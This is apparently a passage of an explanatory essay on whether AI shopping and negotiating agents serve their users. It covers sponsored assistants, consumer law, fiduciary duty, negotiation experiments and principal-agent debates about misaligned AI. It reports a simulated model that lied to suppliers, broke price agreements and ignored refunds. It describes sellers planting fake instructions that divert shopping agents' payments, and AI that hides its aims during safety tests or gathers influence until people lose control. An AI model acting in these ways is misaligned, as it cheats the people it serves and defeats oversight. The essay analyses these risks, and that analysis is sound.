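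A shop's own assistant is less likely to be neutral. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). Sparky may not have caused the gap, because people with a lot to buy may be more likely to use it.

### Labels and subscriptions

One possible remedy is to tell people when an assistant has a sponsor. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest effect.

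A customer can learn from a "Sponsored" label which book has a sponsor, but not that the assistant has been running down the other books. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels were as likely to give up their book as the other persuaded groups, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, too, disclosure protects clients only if it makes them wary. Salvi and colleagues suggest going further, by keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the sales techniques an assistant may use.

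Users could also pay for the assistant themselves, so that its owner would not need money from sellers. In August 2026 ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and it had more than a billion weekly users. Replacing that income would for now take less than a dollar per user per year, though the income is growing quickly and a company could hardly collect from every user.

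Subscribers to ChatGPT's cheap Go plan still see ads, while those on more expensive plans do not. If ads began to influence answers, the people affected would be those who could not or would not pay for a more expensive plan, including naive parties who saw no reason to pay.

The owner of an assistant sold by subscription also has interests of its own. If it runs a shop, it can still have the assistant favour its own goods. Subscribers may cancel if the assistant keeps telling them they are wrong, which gives the owner a reason to make it agreeable.

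### What existing law requires

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) that an AI agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The CMA says that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision, and that an agent which misleads or pressures people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law.

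The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Breaking the law could cost them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

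These rules would cover much of what the flight assistants did, including hiding sponsorships. They might also cover one-sided questions, because the CMA says an agent can mislead by what it leaves out. But a company can follow the rules without putting the customer first. If the travel site clearly disclosed its commission and its ranking, it could probably still recommend the more expensive flight. The book experiment suggests many customers would follow such a recommendation.

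### A duty to put the user first

Owens and Law want AI agents to owe the same fiduciary duty that many human agents owe, which would legally oblige them to put the client first. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that met the client's needs, whatever commission another airline offered. AI companies might object that they cannot guarantee this because they do not fully understand their own models. Owens and Law reply that this is a reason to withhold the agents from release rather than to leave them unregulated.

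A court cannot fine a piece of software, so someone else has to owe any fiduciary duty to users. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this should be the developer, or whoever else controls how the assistant behaves. The developer can change the assistant at any time, in ways that affect users' money, time and mental health. Users cannot see how the developer trained the assistant or check whose interests it serves, and they come to rely on it over months of use. These facts alone do not create a fiduciary duty, since employers also have power over people who depend on them. In Lange's account, the developer takes on the duty by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for users and invites them to rely on it.

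The duty has four parts. Loyalty means not putting the developer's interests above the user's. Care means looking for harms that users cannot see. Good faith means changing the assistant only for reasons that fit what users have come to expect from it. Candour means telling users about important changes.

Loyalty is the strictest of these duties. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business breaches it even if the investment does well, because the client is entitled to a decision free of that conflict. Lange applies a three-step rule from fiduciary law to the developer of an AI assistant. The developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff who design the assistant from those responsible for keeping users engaged. If that fails too, it must stop the activity.

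OpenAI's separation of ads from answers looks like an attempt at the middle step, but Lange is more concerned about training. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can end the commission and keep the advice. If a developer trains an assistant partly on how long people keep using it, the commercial aim becomes part of how the assistant responds and is hard to remove with current methods.

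Courts may not accept that an assistant's helpful manner creates a duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about car dealers who offered to find customers a suitable loan. One of those customers, Mr Johnson, still won his case under the Consumer Credit Act, which does not require anyone to be a fiduciary. A user who has confided in an assistant for a year has a stronger argument for such a duty than he had. But Lange's proposal covers only lasting relationships like that one, so it would probably not protect someone who used a dealer's chatbot once to arrange a car loan.

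The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen opposed an earlier, broader version of this idea in 2019, which would have made online platforms "information fiduciaries" with a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Lange summarises three of their objections. First, the business model creates a conflict of interest, because a company that depends on advertising cannot put its users first without giving up much of its income. Second, courts would struggle to enforce the duty across millions of users. Third, lawmakers might treat the fiduciary label as a solution and drop stronger measures, such as breaking up companies or banning certain kinds of advertising.

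Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This partly answers the worry about stronger measures, but enforcement remains difficult. Li's headphone example shows that a court could read a whole conversation and still not know whether the user got bad advice. Lange's duty concerns how the company makes its decisions, so a court would not need proof that any user lost money, but it would need access to the company's records and training methods.

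Lange largely accepts the objection about built-in conflicts, since the rule's final step requires a company to stop any activity that creates a conflict it cannot control. For some assistants, the company might have to stop training them to keep people engaged. If lawmakers want that result, they could ban the practice directly, which would probably be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

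## How capable an advocate must be

A loyal advocate can still lose to a better negotiator. Its client would then overpay and might never notice. *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for both problems.

### One flea market, run four times

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

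Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. They did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had completed a survey.

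Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly a fifth of a typical price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

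Little of this showed up in the survey. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus market and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily be due to chance.

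Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That may be true, but the sums were small. With 186 deals among 69 people, each person made fewer than three sales and three purchases on average, so worse prices would have cost someone with Haiku about $14 in total. That person could sensibly prefer the Haiku market because they got something there that they really wanted. The bike's owner was not necessarily exploited either, since they might have accepted $38 even knowing what Opus could get.

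The participants were volunteers from a single AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus may also have been better at finding keen buyers and sellers, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at haggling. Because AI agents did all the trading in all four markets, the experiment cannot show whether people with Haiku did worse than they would have by bargaining for themselves, which is the question that matters most to someone who can only afford a weak advocate.

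### When the stronger model does not win

Agents also need to know what their clients want. One agent in Project Deal bought its client a snowboard that he already owned. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices chatted for five minutes about their reading, then traded books through agents. The agents correctly predicted which of two books a client would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times and found that an agent's model mattered more than its instructions. But the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their clients, not because they traded badly.

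The more cooperative agents also deliberately accepted books their clients had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Giving up a client's first choice to help strangers is kind but disloyal to the client. Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair outcome.

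A much larger competition suggests that instructions can matter a lot. Contestants from over 40 countries designed agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Warm agents consistently beat ruthless ones. An agent told to care only about winning did poorly because others kept walking away from it. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out which issues mattered and when it should walk away.

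In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. The difference may be that the employees had only mentioned a preferred bargaining style in a short interview, while the contestants had designed whole strategies. A consumer group could write such a strategy for a naive client who could not write one herself.

The more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one tended to do better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from the deal and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other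 companies' best models. How patient the agents were told to be mattered most, and the client or the advocate's maker can choose that setting.

The weakest models in the study also made a more basic mistake in 19.2% of their negotiations, accepting a contract that lost money for one side. Mid-range models did this in 0.6% of cases and the best models never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weak models, which is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet.

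Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had older AI models haggle over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Against a strong seller, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one. Sellers lost more by having a weak agent. Against a strong buyer, they earned 7% to 14% less than sellers with a strong agent. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly describe property deals. On a $500,000 home, 2% would be $10,000.

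Buyers lost some money because weaker agents sometimes told the seller their client's budget and then paid more than the listed price. The worst of them, a small Qwen model, broke its spending limit in about 12% of cases. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard, so a client may do better to give her advocate a tight limit for each purchase than to show it her bank balance.

A client's alternatives limit how much even a very skilled negotiator can take from her. Suppose a dealer would accept $9,000 for a car, and the client can buy an identical one elsewhere for $10,000. If her advocate knows about the other car and refuses to pay more than $10,000, the dealer's AI can gain at most $1,000 by haggling. To gain more, the AI would have to change what the advocate believes about the car or the alternatives.

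### Sellers who target the agent

AI shoppers still make many mistakes on their own. Agents that Visa tested in 2026 failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television (Roberts, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, 2026). In another test, nine models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips (Manic, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, 2026). Claude Opus never bought it, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

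An advocate's effort also matters. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Agents given only a vague instruction were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when checking product details had a cost. A seller might therefore be able to hide a high unit price just by making it tedious to find.

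Sellers can also try to deceive the agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order meals or hire contractors. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text posing as instructions to the agent. The more capable models mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

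However, a seller could win over even the strong models without deceit, by answering first. Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest to manipulate, chose it every time in some tests. Longer lists of businesses also led to worse choices. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

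This also matters for people without an advocate. In Varian's model, savvy buyers lower everyone's prices because they compare sellers and choose the cheapest. Agents that take the first acceptable offer would give sellers a reason to reply faster but little reason to charge less.

A seller can also use its own AI to work out what buying agents prefer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, set up a mock shop with eight products in each category and recorded how often three AI models chose each product. They gave these figures to a seller's AI, which rewrote the description of one product. That product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer's model. Only a quarter of the rewrites made a statistically significant difference, but the most successful one added almost 24 points.

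The seller's AI had instructions not to invent features, so an advocate that only looked for false claims might have found nothing wrong. Allouah and colleagues told the buying agents to ignore products' positions on the page, but this helped little, and the agents still favoured certain positions. They did judge products labelled "Sponsored" less favourably, which suggests that an agent can allow for advertising that it recognises.

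An AI advocate often has to recognize ads without a label. Agents get much of their information from tool servers, which are programs that answer requests such as a product search. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed 101,363 servers that anyone can use and found signs of advertising on 0.57% of them. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links did not show where they led. Requests to buy a product brought up substantially different ads from requests for information about it.

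Ads of this kind are still rare, although the count leaves out servers that require a login. They threaten an advocate's independence even if it is perfectly loyal, because it could pass on a paid recommendation in the belief that it is neutral. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for every paid result that names the advertiser and the link's destination. The user's software could then display the label regardless of what the agent wrote.

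### An advocate that could set the trap itself

Most of these results favour the more capable advocate. But an advocate that can recognise a trap may also be able to set one, and its client would be even less likely to notice than the employees with Haiku were.

An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a contract contains a trap that will cost the client 100. A loyal advocate stops it with probability d. With probability m, the advocate is disloyal, perhaps because a seller pays its owner or because training gave it aims that nobody intended. A disloyal advocate lets the trap through and takes a further L from the client. Without an advocate she loses 100, so hiring one pays if

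(1 − m) × 100d > mL.

The left side is what she can expect to save and the right side is what she can expect to lose to the advocate. Solving for m gives

m < 100d / (100d + L).

A weak advocate might stop three traps in ten and be able to take only 20 (d = 0.3, L = 20). It is worth having if m is below 0.60. A strong advocate might stop nine in ten but be able to take 500, so it is worth having only if m is below about 0.15.

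| Chance that the advocate is disloyal (m) | Gain from weak advocate (d = 0.3, L = 20) | Gain from strong advocate (d = 0.9, L = 500) | Gain from strong advocate with limited powers (d = 0.9, L = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 27.5 | 60.5 | 83 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 31 | 76 |
| 0.20 | 20 | −28 | 62 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −264 | 6 |

The strong advocate is better than the weak one if m is below about 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.15, the weak one is better, but the strong one is still better than no advocate.

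In the last column, the strong advocate is just as good at spotting traps but can take only 50, perhaps because it can read contracts and give advice but not spend money. It is then worth having unless m exceeds about 0.64. How much an advocate can take depends on its powers as well as its ability, and the client may be able to restrict those powers without losing much protection. But even then, an advocate as persuasive as the chatbots in the book experiment could get a client to hand over the money herself.

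The example also assumes that every contract contains a trap. If only one in ten does, while a disloyal advocate still takes L every time, the client can expect to save a tenth as much. The weak advocate is then worth having only if m is below 0.13, and the strong one only if m is below 0.02. A powerful advocate therefore makes more sense for a rare and dangerous deal than for routine purchases.

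Nobody has measured m for a real advocate. The example gives the strong and weak advocates the same m in each row, but more capable models might be more or less loyal than weaker ones. Hanson's example of a young king or queen who gains from choosing more capable advisers fits a world where neither m nor L rises much with ability. Law courts, rivals and concern for reputation might keep L low for human advisers, but they would work less well on an AI adviser whose thefts nobody could detect.

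A simulation by the testing company Andon Labs shows that skill and dishonesty can go together. Three AI models each ran a vending machine for a virtual year, aiming to make the most profit, according to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*. Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. It also broke 11 price agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It falsely told suppliers that it had cheaper quotes, and it ignored customers' valid refund requests.

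The model deceived only outsiders, in pursuit of the goal it had been given, so this is not evidence that it would cheat its own client. Some clients might even want such an advocate. But the skills it used on its suppliers would also work on a client who could not check what it told her, so she would have to rely entirely on its honesty.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

If checking a deal takes less skill than designing a trap, a client could avoid much of this danger by choosing an advocate skilled enough to recognise most traps but not to invent them. An advocate that stopped seven in ten traps and could take only 50 would be worth having as long as m was below about 0.58.

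Checking a contract may be easier than designing one. The designer has to find terms that profit the seller and look fair, while the checker starts with a finished contract. Some of the checker's work is arithmetic, such as adding up what a broadband plan costs over two years. The profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would protect a weak model from a loss-making contract no matter how skilfully the other side argued for it.

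But the designer can set a trap with one bad clause, so the checker has to understand every clause and how they work together. The trap may also be outside the contract, as with the lender's undisclosed tie to Mr Johnson's dealer.

The designer of a trap can also practise on a copy of the advocate. Suppose the advocate catches 95% of traps, and a seller's AI writes many versions of a contract and tries each one on the copy. If each version independently has a 5% chance of getting through, 20 versions give the seller a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and 100 versions give more than a 99% chance. The seller then uses that version on everyone who has the same advocate. As long as the advocate reacts the same way each time, its success rate against this seller falls from 95% to almost zero.

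Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated a milder form of this problem. Two sellers offered subscriptions, each choosing a price and one of three ways to describe the fees. All the terms were disclosed, but some descriptions took more work to understand. In one version of the market, the AI buyer had a calculator, and in the other it received a verified total price for each offer. Across all possible combinations of offers, the buyer chose the best offer 84% of the time with the calculator and 69% of the time with verified totals.

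Ning then worked out which offers profit-maximizing sellers would make if they knew how each buyer behaved. In the worst case for consumers, the buyer with verified totals gained 53 units and the buyer with the calculator only 33. The calculator led to fewer mistakes overall, but sellers can still exploit the remaining mistakes if they happen at profitable prices. The result is uncertain, since repeating the analysis on resampled scenarios gave anything from a 13-unit advantage for the calculator to a 34-unit advantage for verified totals. The sellers' offers were also calculated, not made by real companies learning from experience. Still, a high score against a fixed set of contracts may be a poor guide to how an advocate will do once sellers have adapted to it.

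One defence that requires little skill is for the advocate to refuse any contract it cannot fully understand. It only has to notice that the terms are unusual and choose a plain contract instead, without working out how the terms would harm its client. This works just as well against a seller's AI that is far more capable, as long as a plain contract is available and the advocate cannot be talked out of its rule.

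Refusing every unusual contract means missing some good ones. Suppose a trap costs the client 100, while an unusual contract without a trap is worth 20 more to her than the plain one. Refusing all unusual contracts then leaves her better off only if more than one in six of them contains a trap. Someone buying broadband may give up very little by following this rule, but someone with an irregular income who needs a loan may find that no lender will offer her a plain one.

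## Whether the economics carries over to a misaligned AI

An advocate that refuses unusual contracts can protect its client from a clever seller, but the client still has to trust the advocate. Economists have studied for decades how much an agent can take from the person it works for, and in their models the amount is usually modest. They disagree with some AI researchers about whether this still holds when the agent is far more capable than its client or has goals other than money.

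### Whether smarter agents take more

The dispute began with a scenario by Paul Christiano. In its first part, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they care about. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. They do well on whatever test people apply, until humans cannot regain control.

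In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson reads this as a prediction that agency rents will explode. He thinks they are more likely to grow in step with the value agents create. If an adviser who adds 100 to a client's wealth keeps 10, one who adds 200 might keep 20, and the client's gain would rise from 90 to 180. Smarter advisers could ruin a client only if the amount they kept grew much faster than the value they added, and Hanson knows of no agency research that predicts this.

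That research has found many factors that make agents harder to control, such as hidden actions, noisy results, a lack of alternative agents, and easy coordination among agents, but intelligence is not among them. Most models assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are still limited. Hanson therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different. But some of the factors he lists may apply strongly to AI, because people cannot easily see why a model acts as it does, and copies of one model might coordinate better than human advisers.

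In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) report that Christiano did not expect AI systems to collect enormous rents. He thinks AI will probably make people richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He worries that AI systems will collect ordinary rents, grow rich on them and hold a rising share of the influence over the future. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off as long as the two countries do not fight.

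Agency models do not cover what an agent does with its earnings. Carlier and Davidson point out that an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer has not extracted an agency rent. Hanson could therefore be right about agency rents even if Christiano is right about their consequences.

The size of the rents still matters, because AI systems would get rich from them. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. Competition could push rents down, since AI is easy to copy and a client could auction a job among many otherwise identical agents.

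Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence in a similar way without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose control over the economy and the state, including the control they exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. Savvy shoppers can lower prices for others only because sellers want their money. If consumers accounted for a shrinking share of the economy, sellers would have less reason to please any of them.

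Sceptics reply that people with loyal and wise AI advisers would ask how to avoid this and follow the advice. But an adviser might correctly tell its client that her country needs to reform its government, and neither of them can bring that about.

Hanson also argued that people should wait to work on such problems until they know more about powerful AI. That advice is out of date, because researchers can now watch AI agents haggle, shop and run simulated businesses.

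### What happened to real child monarchs

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, uses real cases to answer Hanson's example of the twelve-year-old monarch who picks capable advisers. (He is not the economist Mark Armstrong, who surveyed search externalities.) Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his "protector", Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi, regent to the Guangxu Emperor of China, had him put under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at about age ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days.

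Stuart Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, which punish the worst betrayals. He points to politics as an example of how agents behave when they can betray people without being punished. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain a powerful AI, and Armstrong doubts that people can count on them.

The deposed kings are a selected sample, as a reader pointed out. Testing whether a gap in ability is dangerous would require comparing how often child rulers and adult rulers lost their thrones to advisers. Neither side produced those figures. Stuart Armstrong replied that he had mainly wanted to show a kind of agency failure that economists leave out.

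Hanson's claim is also about averages. More capable advisers could make the typical young king richer but also raise his risk of dying. A king might reasonably turn down such advisers even if they raised his expected wealth.

How much a principal delegates also matters. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that a principal should let an agent make every decision for her only if its values almost perfectly match her own. Delegating a particular kind of task can make sense even if their values differ considerably.

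In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice must choose whether to open it. If she decides alone, she always opens it and earns 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, since he can first rule out one of the two wrong amounts. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But half the time he values opening the box by 4 more than she does, and the other half by 3 less, so he earns her only 1.92 and she should decide for herself. If Bob were slightly more loyal or better informed, she would do better to let him decide.

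Bob might also have options that Alice lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call his reach. If the worst deal he could make were better than the best she could make, she should delegate to him even if he were trying to harm her. But his reach can also include ways of hurting her, such as sophisticated manipulation. A king who hires a brilliant accountant to check the taxes gains from the accountant's skill without giving him much reach, whereas a regent who commands the army has a great deal of it.

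### Actions the client never thought of

Carlier and Davidson searched for agency models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, asked several specialists in contract theory, and found two papers. Hanson has said that such models exist and do not show huge rents. When someone asked for examples, he linked three papers, but the questioner reported that in each the agent was the less rational party or both were equally limited.

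Most agency models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if she cannot see what it does. They leave out unawareness, which means not knowing that an action is possible. Suppose a client tells her advocate to cut her monthly bills, expecting it to find cheaper suppliers. It cancels her home insurance, which her instruction gave it a reason to do but which had not occurred to her.

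The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a more extreme case. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that carbon capture is the only way to do it. If another chemical reaction would also work but would kill everyone, she has given the agent an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious. He warned against reading the research as proof that such cases cannot happen.

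People still disagree about whether the designers of an AI will foresee its dangerous actions. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks simple terms in an AI's objective would easily rule them out. An agency model cannot settle this, because the modeler has to assume from the start what the principal foresees.

Hanson replied that real working relationships are full of unawareness, so economists would have had good reason to add it to their models if models without it had failed to explain many real agency problems. He thought his critics should either show that unawareness of AI actions differs in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or build the missing models themselves. He rejected the complaint that such models are too obvious to be useful, since supply and demand models are also obvious but still useful. One of the post's authors conceded that a catastrophic surprise would be far outside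 ordinary experience, which counts against the scenario, but thought it would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

At least one line of economic theory supports Hanson. Carroll, in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, considers a principal who knows that her agent can produce 90 at an effort cost of 10, but suspects that he has other options she cannot foresee. She offers him a third of whatever he produces. The job she knows about would earn him 30 − 10 = 20 after effort, so he will do something else only if it earns him at least as much. His third of the output must then be at least 20, so her two-thirds must be at least 40, whatever his other options are. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, shows that under quite general conditions no other kind of contract guarantees her more than a fixed share does.

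Unawareness alone, then, need not ruin a client. But Carroll's guarantee holds only if the agent wants the pay, output cannot fall below zero, and the principal can measure output. If the agent could easily fake an output of 300 while producing nothing, the principal would pay him 100 and get nothing in return. She could also lose what she already owned if one of his unforeseen actions could destroy it. A misaligned AI might violate all three conditions.

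### A scheming AI as a dishonest employee

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is more optimistic about what agency theory can offer. It sorts AI systems that scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims, into two standard categories. An AI that already acts against its principal and hides it is a case of moral hazard, like an employee who shirks when the boss is away. An AI that behaves well until people trust it with more power is a case of adverse selection, like a used-car seller who conceals a fault until the buyer has paid.

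The comparison is loose because an AI does not sign a contract. The paper suggests treating the AI's public release as the equivalent of signing. On this view, an AI that hides its aims during its developer's safety tests is like the car seller, and one that withholds information from users after release is like the employee.

Different aims are not enough to create an agency problem. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a principal who knew as much as her agent could in theory write a contract that made even an agent with opposed goals serve her. An agent with the same goals can still act against her wishes if they know different things. So agency theory does describe how much a scheming AI can hide, which is an important part of the danger.

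Incentive pay, the usual remedy, is harder to transfer to AI. In the multi-agent paper's example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether a miner works hard. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to, but a $100 bonus for finding gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants the $100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent.

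Carlier and Davidson see less of a difference, because a principal could reward an AI with something else it wants, such as computing power. But she would have to know what it wants, and if it is misaligned, the reward may help it pursue aims that harm her.

A client could instead limit what her AI advocate can do. Economists model this as optimal delegation, and their models don't require the agent to be paid. However, they assume that the limits hold. They can help a client decide whether to let her advocate spend money, but not whether a very capable AI could use persuasion to get around the restriction.

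### What limits exploitation in ordinary markets

Carlier and Davidson note that, besides agency models, economists study "exploitative" contracts, in which an individual makes mistakes when dealing with a more capable firm. In these models the firm is the principal because it writes the contract. A naive client facing a capable AI is in much the same position as that individual, so the models of hotels, lenders and careless shoppers may be a better guide than the story of the young king.

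Naive people lose money in those models, but seldom everything they own. Their losses are limited because the exploiter wants money and repeat business, someone in the market understands the trick, the losses are eventually discovered, and courts can enforce a remedy.

A hotel that overcharges for parking still wants its guests to return, and a lender gains little from a borrower too poor to repay, so both have reason to limit how much they exploit their customers. Many misaligned AIs might show similar restraint, since money helps with almost any aim and customers are a good source of it. But the restraint would last only while the AI needed its customers. Some agreements hold without a court because both sides want to keep dealing with each other, though Carlier and Davidson doubt that this would work with an AI too powerful for the police or the army to control. Such an AI could make copies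 of itself to do the work, coerce people, or cooperate with other AIs instead.

An AI that wanted influence might at first treat its clients better than an honest company would. It could charge less and never cheat, because a good reputation would bring it more clients and more power. Years of excellent service would then be weak evidence of loyalty.

The next limit depends on savvy buyers. In Varian's model, if no human or AI advocate sees the trap, the savvy share is zero and every buyer pays the full 1 that the product is worth to her, however many sellers there are. The model may understate her loss, because it assumes that she sees the price before she buys and refuses to pay more than 1, whereas the loss from a trap that nobody can see has no such cap.

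In the hotel model, when every guest is naive, competition lowers room prices by the full amount of the hidden charge. This more hopeful result depends on all the hotels knowing about the charge and competing for the guests who will pay it. If only one AI has discovered a trap, it has no rivals to force its prices down.

Competition also returns to clients only what sellers gain from a trap. Suppose a trap costs the client 100 and brings the seller 20. If competing sellers all used it, they would lower their prices by 20, and the client would still lose 80. Mark Armstrong mentions a milder case, a lucky charm that is supposed to predict winning lottery numbers. Even if competition makes the charm cheap, it still won't predict the numbers.

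An AI advocate could restore some of this protection even if no human understood the trap. If it recognised the trap and refused the deal, its clients would count as savvy buyers.

Most borrowers did not notice the hidden commissions in British car finance for years, but the lenders kept records that the regulator could use to estimate customers' losses. A misaligned AI might keep no honest records, or cause losses that looked like bad luck. It might also control the figures that people use to judge it, as in Christiano's example of a police force that reduces complaints instead of crime. Clients' satisfaction would be weak evidence that the AI had served them well, since people in the book experiment rated the chatbots that steered them more highly than a search page.

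Stuart Armstrong's objection applies most directly to the courts. Carlier and Davidson think people could probably enforce contracts with AIs about as smart as humans, or use other powerful AIs to enforce them. They are less confident about AIs that become far more capable very quickly. But they argue that if contracts with AIs were unenforceable, people would promptly realise this and stop using AIs, so contracts should be enforceable wherever people do use AIs.

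That argument assumes that people would notice the problem in time, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Some people might also keep using the AI after noticing. Carlier and Davidson accept that in a fierce competition, such as a war, using an AI could be worthwhile despite a significant risk of disaster.

Courts can at least make the AI's owner pay. Britain's CMA already holds businesses responsible for their AI agents as it does for their employees. Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm, and it compensates victims as long as the owner can afford the damages. But if a misaligned AI has also exploited its owner, the court takes money from another victim.

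Hidden losses would weaken all the other limits, because customers who do not know they have lost anything will not leave, warn others or go to court. A misaligned AI whose harm is visible may therefore be no worse than a ruthless company, even if it is very capable. These economic models do not cover an AI that can conceal the harm it does.

### Copying the other side's strategy

People with loyal AIs might not need markets or courts to protect them if they could do whatever a hostile AI does. Christiano examines this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

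Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99% of all influence. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor. He adds that the influence must be flexible, as money is, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

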